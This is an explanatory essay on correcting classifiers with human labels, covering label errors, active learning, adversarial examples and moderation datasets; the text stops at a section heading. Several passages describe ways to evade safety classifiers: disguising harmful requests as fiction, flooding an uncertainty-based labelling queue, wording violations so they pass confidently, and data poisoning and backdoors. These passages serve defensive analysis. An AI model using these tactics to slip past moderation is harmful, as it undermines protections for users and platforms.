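# Using human labels on contested and adversarial inputs to correct classifiers

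## What a disagreement between a person and a classifier can mean

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a probability for each. Some classifiers identify the object in a photograph, and others determine whether a message to a chatbot breaks a rule on violence or self-harm. A classifier learns its classes mostly from labellers, the people who look at inputs and write down a class for each. A competent labeller and a well-trained classifier agree on most inputs. When they disagree, the human label can correct a fault that thousands of easy examples would leave untouched, or it can teach the classifier a mistake, depending on why they disagreed.

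### How a classifier learns, and where it goes wrong

Training starts with a collection of labelled inputs. For each input, the classifier gives every class a probability, and a loss function turns those probabilities into a penalty. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. If a photograph is labelled "dog", the penalty is about 0.1 when the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty over the whole collection. It doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if somebody labels a wolf "dog", training still pushes the classifier towards "dog".

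A classifier will usually label a new input correctly if it resembles many correctly labelled examples. Errors are most common where such examples are scarce, and some classes have very few. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for hateful, violent, sexual and similar text. In its sample of user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. A random set of 10,000 prompts would therefore contain about four examples of self-harm and one or two of hateful threats, which gives a classifier little to learn from.

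A classifier can also learn the wrong rule from plentiful data. Markov and colleagues warn that if most training sentences of the form "X is hateful" are labeled "hateful", a classifier can learn the sentence pattern and ignore what X is. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term shortcuts for rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. More data with the same quirk won't help, since it would only reinforce the shortcut. Because the shortcut works on the training data, the classifier may give a wrong answer with a probability close to 1.

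### Adversarial and contested inputs

One can search for these faults with adversarial inputs, which a person or program makes or chooses in order to produce a wrong classification. The best-known kind is a slightly altered photograph. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed the pixels of photographs that a network had classified correctly, by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. The network then classified the altered pictures as ostriches.

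Rather than changing pixels at random, the procedure searches for the smallest alteration *r* to an image *x* that makes the classifier assign *x* + *r* to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as small worst-case perturbations that make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence.

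The ostrich picture is a sensitivity example because the classifier's answer changes while the true class stays the same. If someone extends a few strokes on a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, and the classifier still answers "3", the、altered digit is an invariance example because the classifier has missed a real change. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an altered input keeps its old label, and a person may have to check it.

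A contested input is one on which competent labellers disagree with each other or with the classifier. For example, the sentence "I will kill you" counts as violence under the content categories that Markov and colleagues drew up, though they concede that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. If a user asks a chatbot for a scene in which a kidnapper says it to his victim, two careful labellers may disagree. One applies the rule on threats and marks the request as a violation, while the other sees dialogue for a thriller and allows it.

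A request can be both adversarial and contested. For example, a user who wants working instructions for an attack may try to get past a safety classifier by asking for a story in which a character explains them. Labellers may then disagree about whether the user wants fiction or is using the story to get the instructions.

### Four explanations

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used classifiers to flag suspicious labels in well-known datasets, then showed each flagged item to five online workers. Each worker said whether the item showed the class in the dataset, the class the classifier predicted, both, or neither. These answers roughly correspond to four explanations of a disagreement: the classifier is wrong, the labeller is wrong, both answers are defensible, or the input has no valid label. However,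 "neither" also covers items for which a third class is correct and both the labeller and the classifier are wrong.

If the classifier is wrong, as with the ostriches, developers should add the input to the training data with the human label and retrain the classifier. A single example rarely changes the classifier much. If a shortcut caused the error, it helps to add examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Markov and colleagues wrote sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. Only the sentences about people were hateful, so neither the insult nor the subject alone was enough for a sentence to be labeled hateful.

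Labellers also make mistakes because they tire, or because they judge by keywords instead of reading carefully, as annotation staff told Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. Strictly, a label error is a label that the labeller would withdraw after a careful second look. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

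This is a sensible test, but it can miss a labeller who consistently misunderstands the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who had to rate the safety of a chatbot's reply but seem to have rated the whole conversation. A labeller who does this will mark a harmless reply to a vile question as unsafe, and will do so again next month unless the second review includes rereading the instructions. The label needs correcting, the labeller needs feedback, and any earlier labels based on the same misreading need checking.

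Sometimes a person and a classifier disagree and neither is wrong. Label variation means differences between labels that are each defensible. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views cannot all hold. The source of the variation matters a good deal. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Berlin decided", where Berlin could be labelled a place or an organisation. If the instructions don't cover cities that stand for governments, each labeller will decide individually, and the solution is to rewrite the category definition.

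Other differences remain however carefully the instructions are written, because labellers bring different experience and values to the input. The sources disagree on how to handle these differences. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions and a better set of categories as remedies for subjectivity, as they do for unclear wording. Plank would keep every labeller's answer, because merging them into a single label throws information away. One way to keep that information is a soft label, a training target that spreads probability over several classes. If seven labellers in ten call a comment toxic, the target for "toxic" can be 0.7.

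Which course is better seems to depend on what the label is for. If a company that runs a chatbot decides to allow threats in fiction, labellers can apply that decision whether or not they agree with it. But if a label is meant to record how readers take a remark, telling them how to take it defeats the purpose. The two cases are not always easy to separate. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clearing up an ambiguous safety policy often means choosing between values. Some of the annotators in their data apparently thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject when a user said something objectionable, while the reference labels marked such replies as safe. The policy hadn't settled the question, and anyone rewriting it would have to choose between the two views.

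Some inputs have no valid label, for example because a finger covers the lens or the object in the picture belongs to none of the available classes. Harvey and colleagues call a case impossible when the data don't contain enough information to determine the label, and they distinguish this from ambiguity in the instructions. Such inputs are usually discarded, but it helps to check first whether someone removed the information before the input reached the labeller. A slur that a group has reclaimed, another example in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, may be impossible to judge from the text alone but easy once the labeller knows who wrote it. If that context can be restored, the input should stay. Otherwise, forcing a choice adds a guess to the training data, which is a reason to give labellers an "I don't know" option, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

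Mistaking one explanation for another has practical consequences. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, the next group of annotators would have disagreed too. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right either. Annotators can share a misreading and a classifier can learn it from their labels, so looking only at disagreements won't expose the error.

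### The correction loop

In practice, correction is a repeated cycle of five steps: select inputs, collect labels, resolve disputes, retrain, and test on fresh inputs. The system Markov and colleagues describe is a useful example because it includes the routine parts.

Selection comes first because labelling costs money and most inputs would add nothing new to the classifier's training. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which inputs to label, ranking them by a score called its selection rule. The OpenAI team drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and ran the current classifier over it. From this sample they took some inputs at random, some that the classifier rated as likely to be undesired, and some that it gave a probability near 0.5, where it was least certain. The random portion keeps part of the training data close to what users send.

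Labellers assign classes by following written instructions. A model can do some of this work as a machine rater, but not all of it. If the aim is to learn what people prefer, a model's answer is unsuitable, however plausible it looks, because it doesn't come from a person. Harvey and colleagues classify this as a problem of annotator identity.

Disputed labels go to adjudication, in which a person or panel examines the input again and confirms or replaces the label. A common way to find candidates is to compare a classifier's answers with the human labels and send mismatches to a human auditor, according to *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023). The classifier should not have trained on the labels it is checking, since it may have memorised them. Markov and colleagues therefore split their training set in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the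 other. They audited a random portion of the mismatches, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, they sent every mismatch back for a new label rather than adopting the classifier's answers. The team also held regular sessions on borderline cases and on conflicts between annotators and auditors, and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

The retrained classifier must be tested on both ordinary and adversarial inputs, none of them used in training. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, so a classifier can pass an ordinary test and still get the inputs in those pockets wrong. Ordinary inputs are needed to check whether retraining has made the classifier worse elsewhere. If a test consisted entirely of disguised violent requests, for example, a classifier that answered "violent" to every message would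 get a perfect score. The adversarial inputs should also be new, made against the retrained classifier, because success on the old ones may show only that it has learned those particular tricks. The test labels need checking too. Northcutt and colleagues call it a fallacy to presume them correct merely because the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Origins

The parts of this loop come from two lines of research. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several models on the same data and asking a teacher about inputs on which the models split evenly between positive and negative. Lewis and Gale introduced uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). It needs only one classifier and asks about the inputs that classifier is least sure of. They had rare classes in mind, because if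 one text in a thousand belongs to a class, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no member of it. Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, while studying what such networks learn. They also proposed feeding the examples back into training, and compared this to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of retraining on the examples a model gets most wrong.

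## How to choose the inputs that people should label

Query by committee and uncertainty sampling both assume that a human label is most useful on inputs where models disagree or are uncertain. Later selection rules mostly keep that assumption but measure disagreement or uncertainty differently, so two rules applied to the same batch will often select different inputs for people to label.

### Five rules and one small batch

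Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into dog, wolf and fox. Let *p*₁ be the largest of its three probabilities and *p*₂ the second largest. Least confidence scores each photograph by 1 − *p*₁ and selects the highest scores. The margin rule scores by *p*₁ − *p*₂ and selects the lowest scores, which belong to photographs where the top two classes nearly tie. Entropy uses all three probabilities. Its score, −Σ *p* ln *p* summed over the classes, is highest when the classes are equally probable.

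Vote entropy measures how much a committee disagrees. It is −Σ *v* ln *v*, summed over the classes, where *v* is the share of the committee's votes that a class receives, and it is zero when the vote is unanimous. Training several networks to form a committee takes a lot of compute. A substitute that takes less is to run one network several times, with a different random set of its units switched off each time, and count each run as a committee member.

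The fifth rule selects the images closest to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the classifier's answer changes. To measure the distance, it runs much the same search that produced the images misclassified as ostriches, but accepts any wrong class. Each image's score is the size of the smallest alteration found, usually the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

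Here are four photographs with invented probabilities, votes from a committee of five, and distances:

| Photograph | Dog, wolf, fox | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | Votes | Vote entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.46, 0.40, 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
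| D | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the budget covers only one label, least confidence would select B, entropy would select C, the distance rule would select D, and the margin rule and the committee would both select A. Photograph C might show a blurred animal at dusk. Every committee member predicts "dog" with low confidence, so the committee agrees even though no member is confident. Entropy tends to select such pictures, and labellers may well disagree about them.

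Labels near the boundary are useful because even a small error in the classifier's estimate can change its answer there. With two classes, if the true probability of the positive class is 0.95, an estimate of 0.6 still leads to the right answer, but if it is 0.55, an estimate of 0.49 leads to the wrong one. *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this two-class case and proves that, for several standard types of classifier, concentrating the training examples around the boundary enlarges the region where the classifier is right, provided that the boundary is smooth. The proof concerns the true boundary, but a selection rule can use only the classifier's current boundary, which may be badly misplaced early in training.

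Computing the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary is impractical for a deep network. In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear around the image, moves the image just across the resulting straight boundary, and repeats from there until the predicted class changes. The estimate is an upper bound because a smaller perturbation may also change the class. In every round, they trained a network, drew a random pool of unlabelled images, attacked each one, and requested labels for those with the smallest perturbations. They then added both the original and the perturbed version of each selected image to the training set, with the same label.

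Ducoffe and Precioso tested their selection rule with two small networks on handwritten digits, photographs of shoes and handbags, and doodles. On the digits, one of the networks reached 82.8% accuracy with 100 labels chosen by their rule, against 77.6% with random selection and 58.0% with entropy. With 1,000 labels the figures were 98.0%, 95.3% and 96.4%, and training on the full set of 60,000 gave 99.0%. With 100 labels on the shoes and handbags, however, random selection reached 95.5% and their rule 94.6%, so their statement that the rule always beat random selection isn't quite accurate.

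Some of the gain may also come from the perturbed copies, because they gave the network two training images per label, while random selection gave it only one. A copy can safely reuse the original image's label only if the perturbation is too small to change the true class, which Ducoffe and Precioso treat as true by definition.

Entropy probably starts poorly for two reasons. One is the misplaced early boundary. Ducoffe and Precioso suggest the other, which is that the top-scoring images resemble each other. The classifier may learn little more from ten nearly identical photographs of a dog that looks like a wolf than from one. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) describes a variant of the margin rule that deals with this by grouping inputs according to their two most probable classes and sampling evenly from the groups.

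### Errors made with high confidence

Suppose photograph D shows a wolf, but somebody has altered its pixels so that the classifier labels it "dog". All three rules based on probabilities rank it last, so no labeller will see it. Ducoffe and Precioso argue that adversarial examples discredit uncertainty as a selection criterion for deep networks for this reason. An ordinary committee may not help either, because an attack built against one network often works on others trained on similar data.

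A classifier can be very confident about an input that is very close to its decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the boundary is the log-odds divided by the classifier's steepness, which is how much the log-odds change per unit of distance. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to log-odds of about 3.9, so the distance is about 1 if the steepness is 4 and about 0.1 if it is 40. A linear classifier is equally steep everywhere, so confidence and distance rank its inputs in the same order. A deep network's steepness varies from place to place, so the two rankings can differ.

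The distance rule catches D because the attacker stopped soon after crossing the boundary. It could miss an image that the attacker had pushed further into the wrong region, or an unaltered photograph that triggers a shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that has learned to tell grass from sand will call a cow in the desert a camel, possibly with great confidence. Something similar has happened in medicine. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for drains and miss untreated patients.

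Training more networks on the same cows and camels won't necessarily help, since each tends to learn the simplest rule that fits. Lee and colleagues instead train several classifiers to disagree. These classifiers, called "heads", are small final parts of one network and share the rest of it. Every head must classify the labelled training images correctly. On a second, unlabelled set, which includes cases such as cows on sand, training penalises any pair of heads whose answers depend on each other.

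The penalty is the mutual information between two heads, Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))], summed over all pairs of answers *a* and *b*. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. If each head's answer is "cow" half the time, the mutual information is ln 2, about 0.69, both when the heads always agree and when they always differ. A head therefore cannot lower the penalty by reversing the background rule on the unlabelled images, as it could if the heads were simply rewarded for different answers. It has to use another feature, such as the animal.

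For each image, the selection rule then sums the differences |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)| between the heads' outputs, and the images with the largest totals go to a labeller. If the animal head gives the desert cow a "camel" probability of 0.05 and the background head gives it 0.95, the difference is 0.9 even though both heads are confident. The labels show which head is right most often, and that head becomes the classifier.

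Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which all the labelled waterbirds appeared over water and all the landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With two heads and 16 labels, their method reached 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better network raised that only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned a good rule.

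The result is encouraging for dealing with shortcuts, but the test involved misleading backgrounds and no attacks. It also depended on an unlabelled set in which the shortcut sometimes fails. If every cow in that set had also stood on grass, nothing in the data would have led the heads to separate the animal from the background. Results on other datasets were mixed. On celebrity faces, the method's worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a competing method reached 81.1% when its designers tuned it with group labels.

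### How many labels selection can save

A one-dimensional example is the easiest way to see how many labels we could save by choosing inputs well. Suppose messages are spread evenly on a severity scale from 0 to 1, and the correct label is "violation" above some unknown threshold. Learning the classifier then means finding the threshold. If people label *m* messages chosen at random, they narrow its location to a gap of about 1/*m*, so reaching a target error *e* takes about 1/*e* labels.

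When the algorithm can choose which messages people label, it first asks about a message at 0.5. If the labeller allows it, the threshold must be higher, so the algorithm next asks about a message at 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so reaching an error of *e* takes about log₂(1/*e*) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, that means about 10 labels, compared with about 1,000 without selection.

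Disagreement-based active learning extends this search to other classifiers. The algorithm keeps every candidate classifier that fits the labels so far and requests a label for an input only if two of them disagree about it. On the line, the candidates are thresholds, and they disagree only inside the interval that the search hasn't ruled out.

Noise complicates the search, because one wrong label could eliminate the best candidate. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits the first real progress on this problem to an algorithm that Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published in 2006, and a simpler one followed in 2007. These algorithms discard a candidate only when its error on the labels is clearly worse than the best one's. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, give the resulting label counts. Let *n* be the error rate of the best candidate, measured against the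 labels, and let *e* now be the extra error that the learner will accept on top of *n*. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors:

- random selection needs about 1/*e* + *n*/*e*² labels;
- disagreement-based selection needs about log(1/*e*) + *n*²/*e*² labels.

The squared terms come from the labels needed to compare the candidates that remain once the easily eliminated ones are ruled out. These candidates disagree on roughly a fraction *n* of the inputs, so to detect a difference of *e* in overall error, the learner must detect a difference of *e*/*n* within that fraction. Measuring a proportion to within *e*/*n* takes about (*n*/*e*)² labels. Random selection needs 1/*n* times as many, because only a fraction *n* of its labels fall where the candidates disagree.

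Label noise removes most of the advantage when the target error is small. With a target error *e* of 0.001 and no noise, the formulas give about 1,000 labels for random selection and 7 for disagreement-based selection. With a noise rate *n* of 0.1, they give about 101,000 and 10,000. Disagreement-based selection still reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/*n*, here ten, but this factor no longer grows as the target error shrinks. At *n* = 0.4 the factor is only 2.5, and the constants omitted from the formulas could cancel it.

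One of those constants is the disagreement coefficient, which measures the size of the region of disagreement relative to how much the remaining candidates differ from the best one. It is 2 for the threshold on a line but can be much larger for other classifiers. If it is small, no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For the noisy threshold, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that matches the disagreement-based methods and comes within a factor of log log(1/*e*) of the optimum.

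The formulas cover the worst case, where noise is concentrated on the inputs the candidates disagree about. If labellers made independent mistakes at the same modest rate on all inputs, an algorithm could ask several people about each message and keep halving the interval. But the worst case is realistic, because contested inputs tend to lie near category boundaries. In the formulas, *n* also includes label variation and any pattern too complex for the candidates to represent, so more careful labellers can't always reduce it.

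Chen and colleagues also study labels that an adversary corrupts on purpose. If the first answer in the threshold search is false, a naive algorithm discards the half that contains the threshold and requests every later label from the wrong half, so it may never recover even if all the later labels are uncorrupted. A learner that requests a label for every input eventually recovers from the false labels, provided their share of the total keeps shrinking. Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids ruling candidates out permanently, and prove that the number of extra labels it needs is roughly proportional to the total corruption.

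### Inputs the model could not learn

In theory, choosing which inputs to label never has to require more labels than random sampling, because an active learner can always sample at random. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) starts from this argument. But the argument applies to the best possible algorithm, and the selection rules people use in practice can do worse than random sampling.

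*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. The methods started with a labelled portion of each dataset and repeatedly chose another 10% of the pool, for which the researchers then revealed the existing labels. Across five models and four datasets, the methods almost never beat random selection, and some did worse. To check whether the thousands of possible answers were the cause, the researchers built two smaller datasets with 20 answers each, one on sports and one on food, and found much the same.

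To find the cause, they recorded how much probability the model gave to each example's correct answer during training and how much that probability varied. For some examples it stayed low throughout, which meant that the model never learned them. Many of these came in groups: questions that required reading a word on a wall, questions that needed outside knowledge, and questions such as "What is on the shelf?", which can have several correct answers. Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. The selection methods tended to pick them because the model was uncertain about them, and it remained uncertain even after people labeled them. When the researchers removed such examples from the pool, active learning became more efficient.

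The models date from 2019 or earlier, and newer ones read text in photographs much better, so they might handle the same questions today. The problem would remain for other questions, because an uncertainty rule measures only how uncertain the model is now, not whether a label will help. If labelling a group of inputs and retraining leaves the model just as uncertain about similar ones, buying more labels for that group makes little sense. The shelf question needs clearer wording or a target that accepts several answers instead.

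### Selection in a moderation system

Selection worked much better in the 2022 moderation system at OpenAI, where the main difficulty was that violations were rare. Markov and colleagues combined random samples with likely violations and uncertain cases. They report that active learning found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling and improved performance on rare categories by up to a factor of ten. Even a smaller gain matters when random sampling finds so few violations. If the full 22-fold gain had applied to self-harm, a batch of 10,000 prompts would have contained about 88 self-harm examples instead of four.

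The team also kept large groups of similar prompts from crowding out small ones. After merging the three samples, they weighted each group of prompts that shared certain metadata by the square root of its size. If one group had 10,000 prompts and another had 100, the larger group would get 10 times the weight of the smaller one instead of 100 times.

A selection rule requires a working classifier, and Markov and colleagues had trouble finding suitable public data to train one for self-harm and graphic violence. They wrote prompt templates, used the language model GPT-3 to generate texts from them, and trained the first version of the classifier on those texts. Once they had a large set of properly labelled data, they tried adding twice as much generated text, with labels taken from the instructions used to generate it. This made the classifier worse, and they suspect that too many of those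 labels were wrong.

The three samples don't cover all confident errors equally well. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Selecting likely violations can find this kind of false alarm because its score is high. A violation that the classifier confidently allows has a low score, so only the random sample can include it. If the classifier confidently misses one self-harm prompt in ten, and self-harm prompts are as rare as Markov and colleagues observed, labellers would have to read about 25,000 random prompts to find one such miss.

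### Generating boundary cases

A developer can create rare cases instead of waiting for them to appear. People can write inputs meant to fool the classifier, or a model can generate candidates in bulk. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated images with a model and used disagreement to decide which ones to keep.

One model reads a written safety policy and proposes a scene that might lie close to a boundary of the policy, and an image generator then produces it. In one example, puppies sit in separate transparent compartments in a bright shopping mall, displayed like products in a vending machine. The picture looks cheerful, but the policy prohibits animal exploitation. The target classifier and three machine raters then label the image independently. The system keeps it as a hard example in either of two cases:

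- the three raters agree with each other but not with the target, which suggests that the target is wrong;
- the raters disagree among themselves, which suggests that the image is difficult or the policy unclear.

If the raters agree, their shared answer becomes the label. If they disagree, they see each other's arguments and vote again. If they still disagree, a "Jury" of three stronger models decides by majority. The system also records which ideas led to disagreement. About a quarter of later proposals are variations on those ideas, and the rest are new.

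Liu and colleagues followed 392 proposals through this process. The raters all agreed with the target on 347, agreed with each other but not with the target on seven, and split on 38. Discussion settled 27 of the splits. The remaining 11 images, 2.8% of the total, went to the Jury, which was unanimous on nine.

To find out whether the selected images were useful, the researchers put them in the target's prompt. For each test image, the system retrieved the four most similar labelled examples and showed them to the target along with the policy. The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of unsafe images that the target allowed:

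| What the target received | False negative rate | Unsafe images missed, of 872 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy and no examples | 0.875 | about 763 |
| Policy text alone | 0.413 | about 360 |
| Policy and four examples from 350 ordinary ones | 0.297 | about 259 |
| Policy and four examples from 50 selected by disagreement | 0.245 | about 214 |

The policy text produced the largest improvement. Examples helped further, and the 50 hard ones helped more than a pool seven times as large. The 95% intervals for the last two rates, roughly 0.27 to 0.33 and 0.22 to 0.27, overlap slightly, but the difference could still be real, especially since both conditions used the same test images. However, Liu and colleagues generated each pool only once for this comparison and didn't test 50 ordinary examples, so it is hard to separate the effect of selection from that of pool size.

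A larger problem is that the test set contains few safe images. Liu and colleagues began with 1,796 images and kept the 918 that an older model had misclassified without the policy. Of these, 872 were unsafe and 46 were safe. A classifier that called every image unsafe would therefore have a precision of 0.95, meaning that 95% of its warnings would be correct. This makes the precision of 0.971 with hard examples less impressive. It corresponds to about 20 false alarms on the 46 safe images, compared with about 17 for the policy alone. The examples may have taught the target where the boundary lies, or they may partly have just made it more likely to answer "unsafe".

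The benefit also varied by setting. Gemma, a model from a different family, improved from 0.728 with the policy alone to 0.515 with hard examples, but Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 0.726 to 0.704. When an older set of models generated and labelled the examples, the main target went from 0.413 to 0.405, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On a private collection of more than 3,000 real advertisements, hard examples lowered the false negative rate by 2.8 percentage points beyond the policy's effect, and precision fell by about one point.

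The labels came from machine raters. The first three were separate calls to Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the main target. This may be why they so seldom agreed on a label that contradicted the target's. If the raters and the target misread the policy in the same way, the error would be hidden among the 347 agreements, so people should check some of those too.

Liu and colleagues asked two trained experts to label 200 of the private images without knowing how the system had chosen them. The experts disagreed on 24 of the 100 images selected by machine disagreement and on 17 of the 100 ordinary ones. The interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so it is unclear whether machine disagreement picks out images that people find difficult. It is also unclear whether retraining a classifier on the selected images would improve it, since the researchers used them only in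 prompts.

*General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses against written safety rules. The system uses disagreement to choose cases for human experts to correct, and accepts some of the model's confident answers as labels without review. The paper reports that this reduced manual labelling by more than 65%, with performance comparable to training on a fully labelled set. The saving depends on the unreviewed answers being right, and an adversarial error in one of them would go unnoticed.

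### When an attacker supplies the pool

A moderation system draws its unlabelled pool from users, some of whom are hostile. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. In an early attack on spam filters, the attacker didn't need access to the labels. They sent normal-looking emails from a blacklisted address, the system automatically treated the emails as spam, and the updated filter began to associate ordinary words with spam.

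Active learning gives attackers another opportunity, because the inputs determine what people label. Suppose a team labels the 500 most uncertain messages each day. An attacker who can estimate the classifier's scores could submit 500 messages that score very close to 0.5 and take up all 500 places. The same attacker could also word real violations so that the classifier confidently allows them, and so keep them from the labellers. Accurate labelling doesn't prevent either attack, because both change which inputs the labellers see.

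Choosing some of the inputs to label at random limits the damage, because the attacker can't raise a message's chance of being picked this way by changing its score. Limiting how many inputs one account can contribute also helps, unless the attacker controls many accounts. Miller and colleagues describe training the classifier with and without the new examples to check whether those examples reduce accuracy on data known to be clean. This check requires trusted data collected before the attack. It can also miss a backdoor, which is an attack that changes the classifier's answer only when a particular pattern is present, such as glasses on a face.

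## Whether a perturbed image keeps its original label

Ducoffe and Precioso gave each perturbed image the label of the original photograph without having anyone look at the perturbed version. Adversarial training, the standard defence against such images, also copies labels this way, on a much larger scale. This saves a lot of labelling and usually does no harm. But some perturbations change what people see, and these perturbations seem to become more common as classifiers get harder to fool.

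### The assumption in adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a classifier to the worst perturbation it can find for each image. It looks for the internal numbers θ that solve this problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (*x*, *y*) of max { *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its label, *f* the classifier with parameters θ, *L* the loss, δ a perturbation and ε its maximum allowed size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, which means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8.

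In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) search for each perturbation δ in ten steps. Each step moves each colour value two levels in whichever direction would increase the loss, and limits its total change to eight levels. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

The formula uses *y*, the label of *x*, for *x* + δ as well, so it assumes that people would still give the perturbed image that label. Most robustness tests assume this too, because they count any answer other than the original label as an error. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) state in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that they assume their perturbations are too small to change the true class.

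In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) require that the class people most often choose for an image be the same before and after the change, which lets researchers check the assumption that the image keeps its label. Their definition also excludes images with two correct labels. Otherwise an attacker could change the classifier's answer from "dog" to "ball" on a picture of a dog with a ball and claim to have fooled it.

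### Why a distance limit cannot guarantee the label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what happens when the assumption is false. They posit a labelling oracle, *O*, which gives every possible image its true class, or the symbol ⊥ if the image belongs to no class. In practice the oracle is a group of people. This lets them define sensitivity and invariance examples formally. For an image *x* that the classifier gets right, and a limit ε:

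- a sensitivity example is an image *x*\* within distance ε of *x* for which *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*);
- an invariance example is an image *x*\* within distance ε of *x* for which *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*), although *O*(*x*\*) is a class other than *O*(*x*).

The definition of a sensitivity example relies on the distance limit, not the oracle, to keep the true class fixed. If a perturbation within that limit does change the true class and the classifier correctly changes its prediction, the image can still count as a sensitivity example, so a correct prediction counts as an error.

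A limit on the size of a perturbation would ensure that an image keeps its label only if distance followed human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image of the same class as *x* is closer to *x* than any image of another class. Ordinary pixel distances are far from meeting this condition. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 units, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier trained to ignore every change of 19 units would have to label the pineapple image a goldfinch, while one trained to ignore only smaller changes might still change its label in response to the noise.

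A better distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone who had a distance aligned with the oracle, and one labelled example of each class, could classify any new image by copying the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that this label is correct.

The safe limit also differs between images. Let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct class of *x*. A large photograph of a small object has a low ε\*, since covering the object changes few pixels. Adversarial training normally uses a single ε for all images, which can easily be too small for some and too large for others.

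### Handwritten digits that people relabelled

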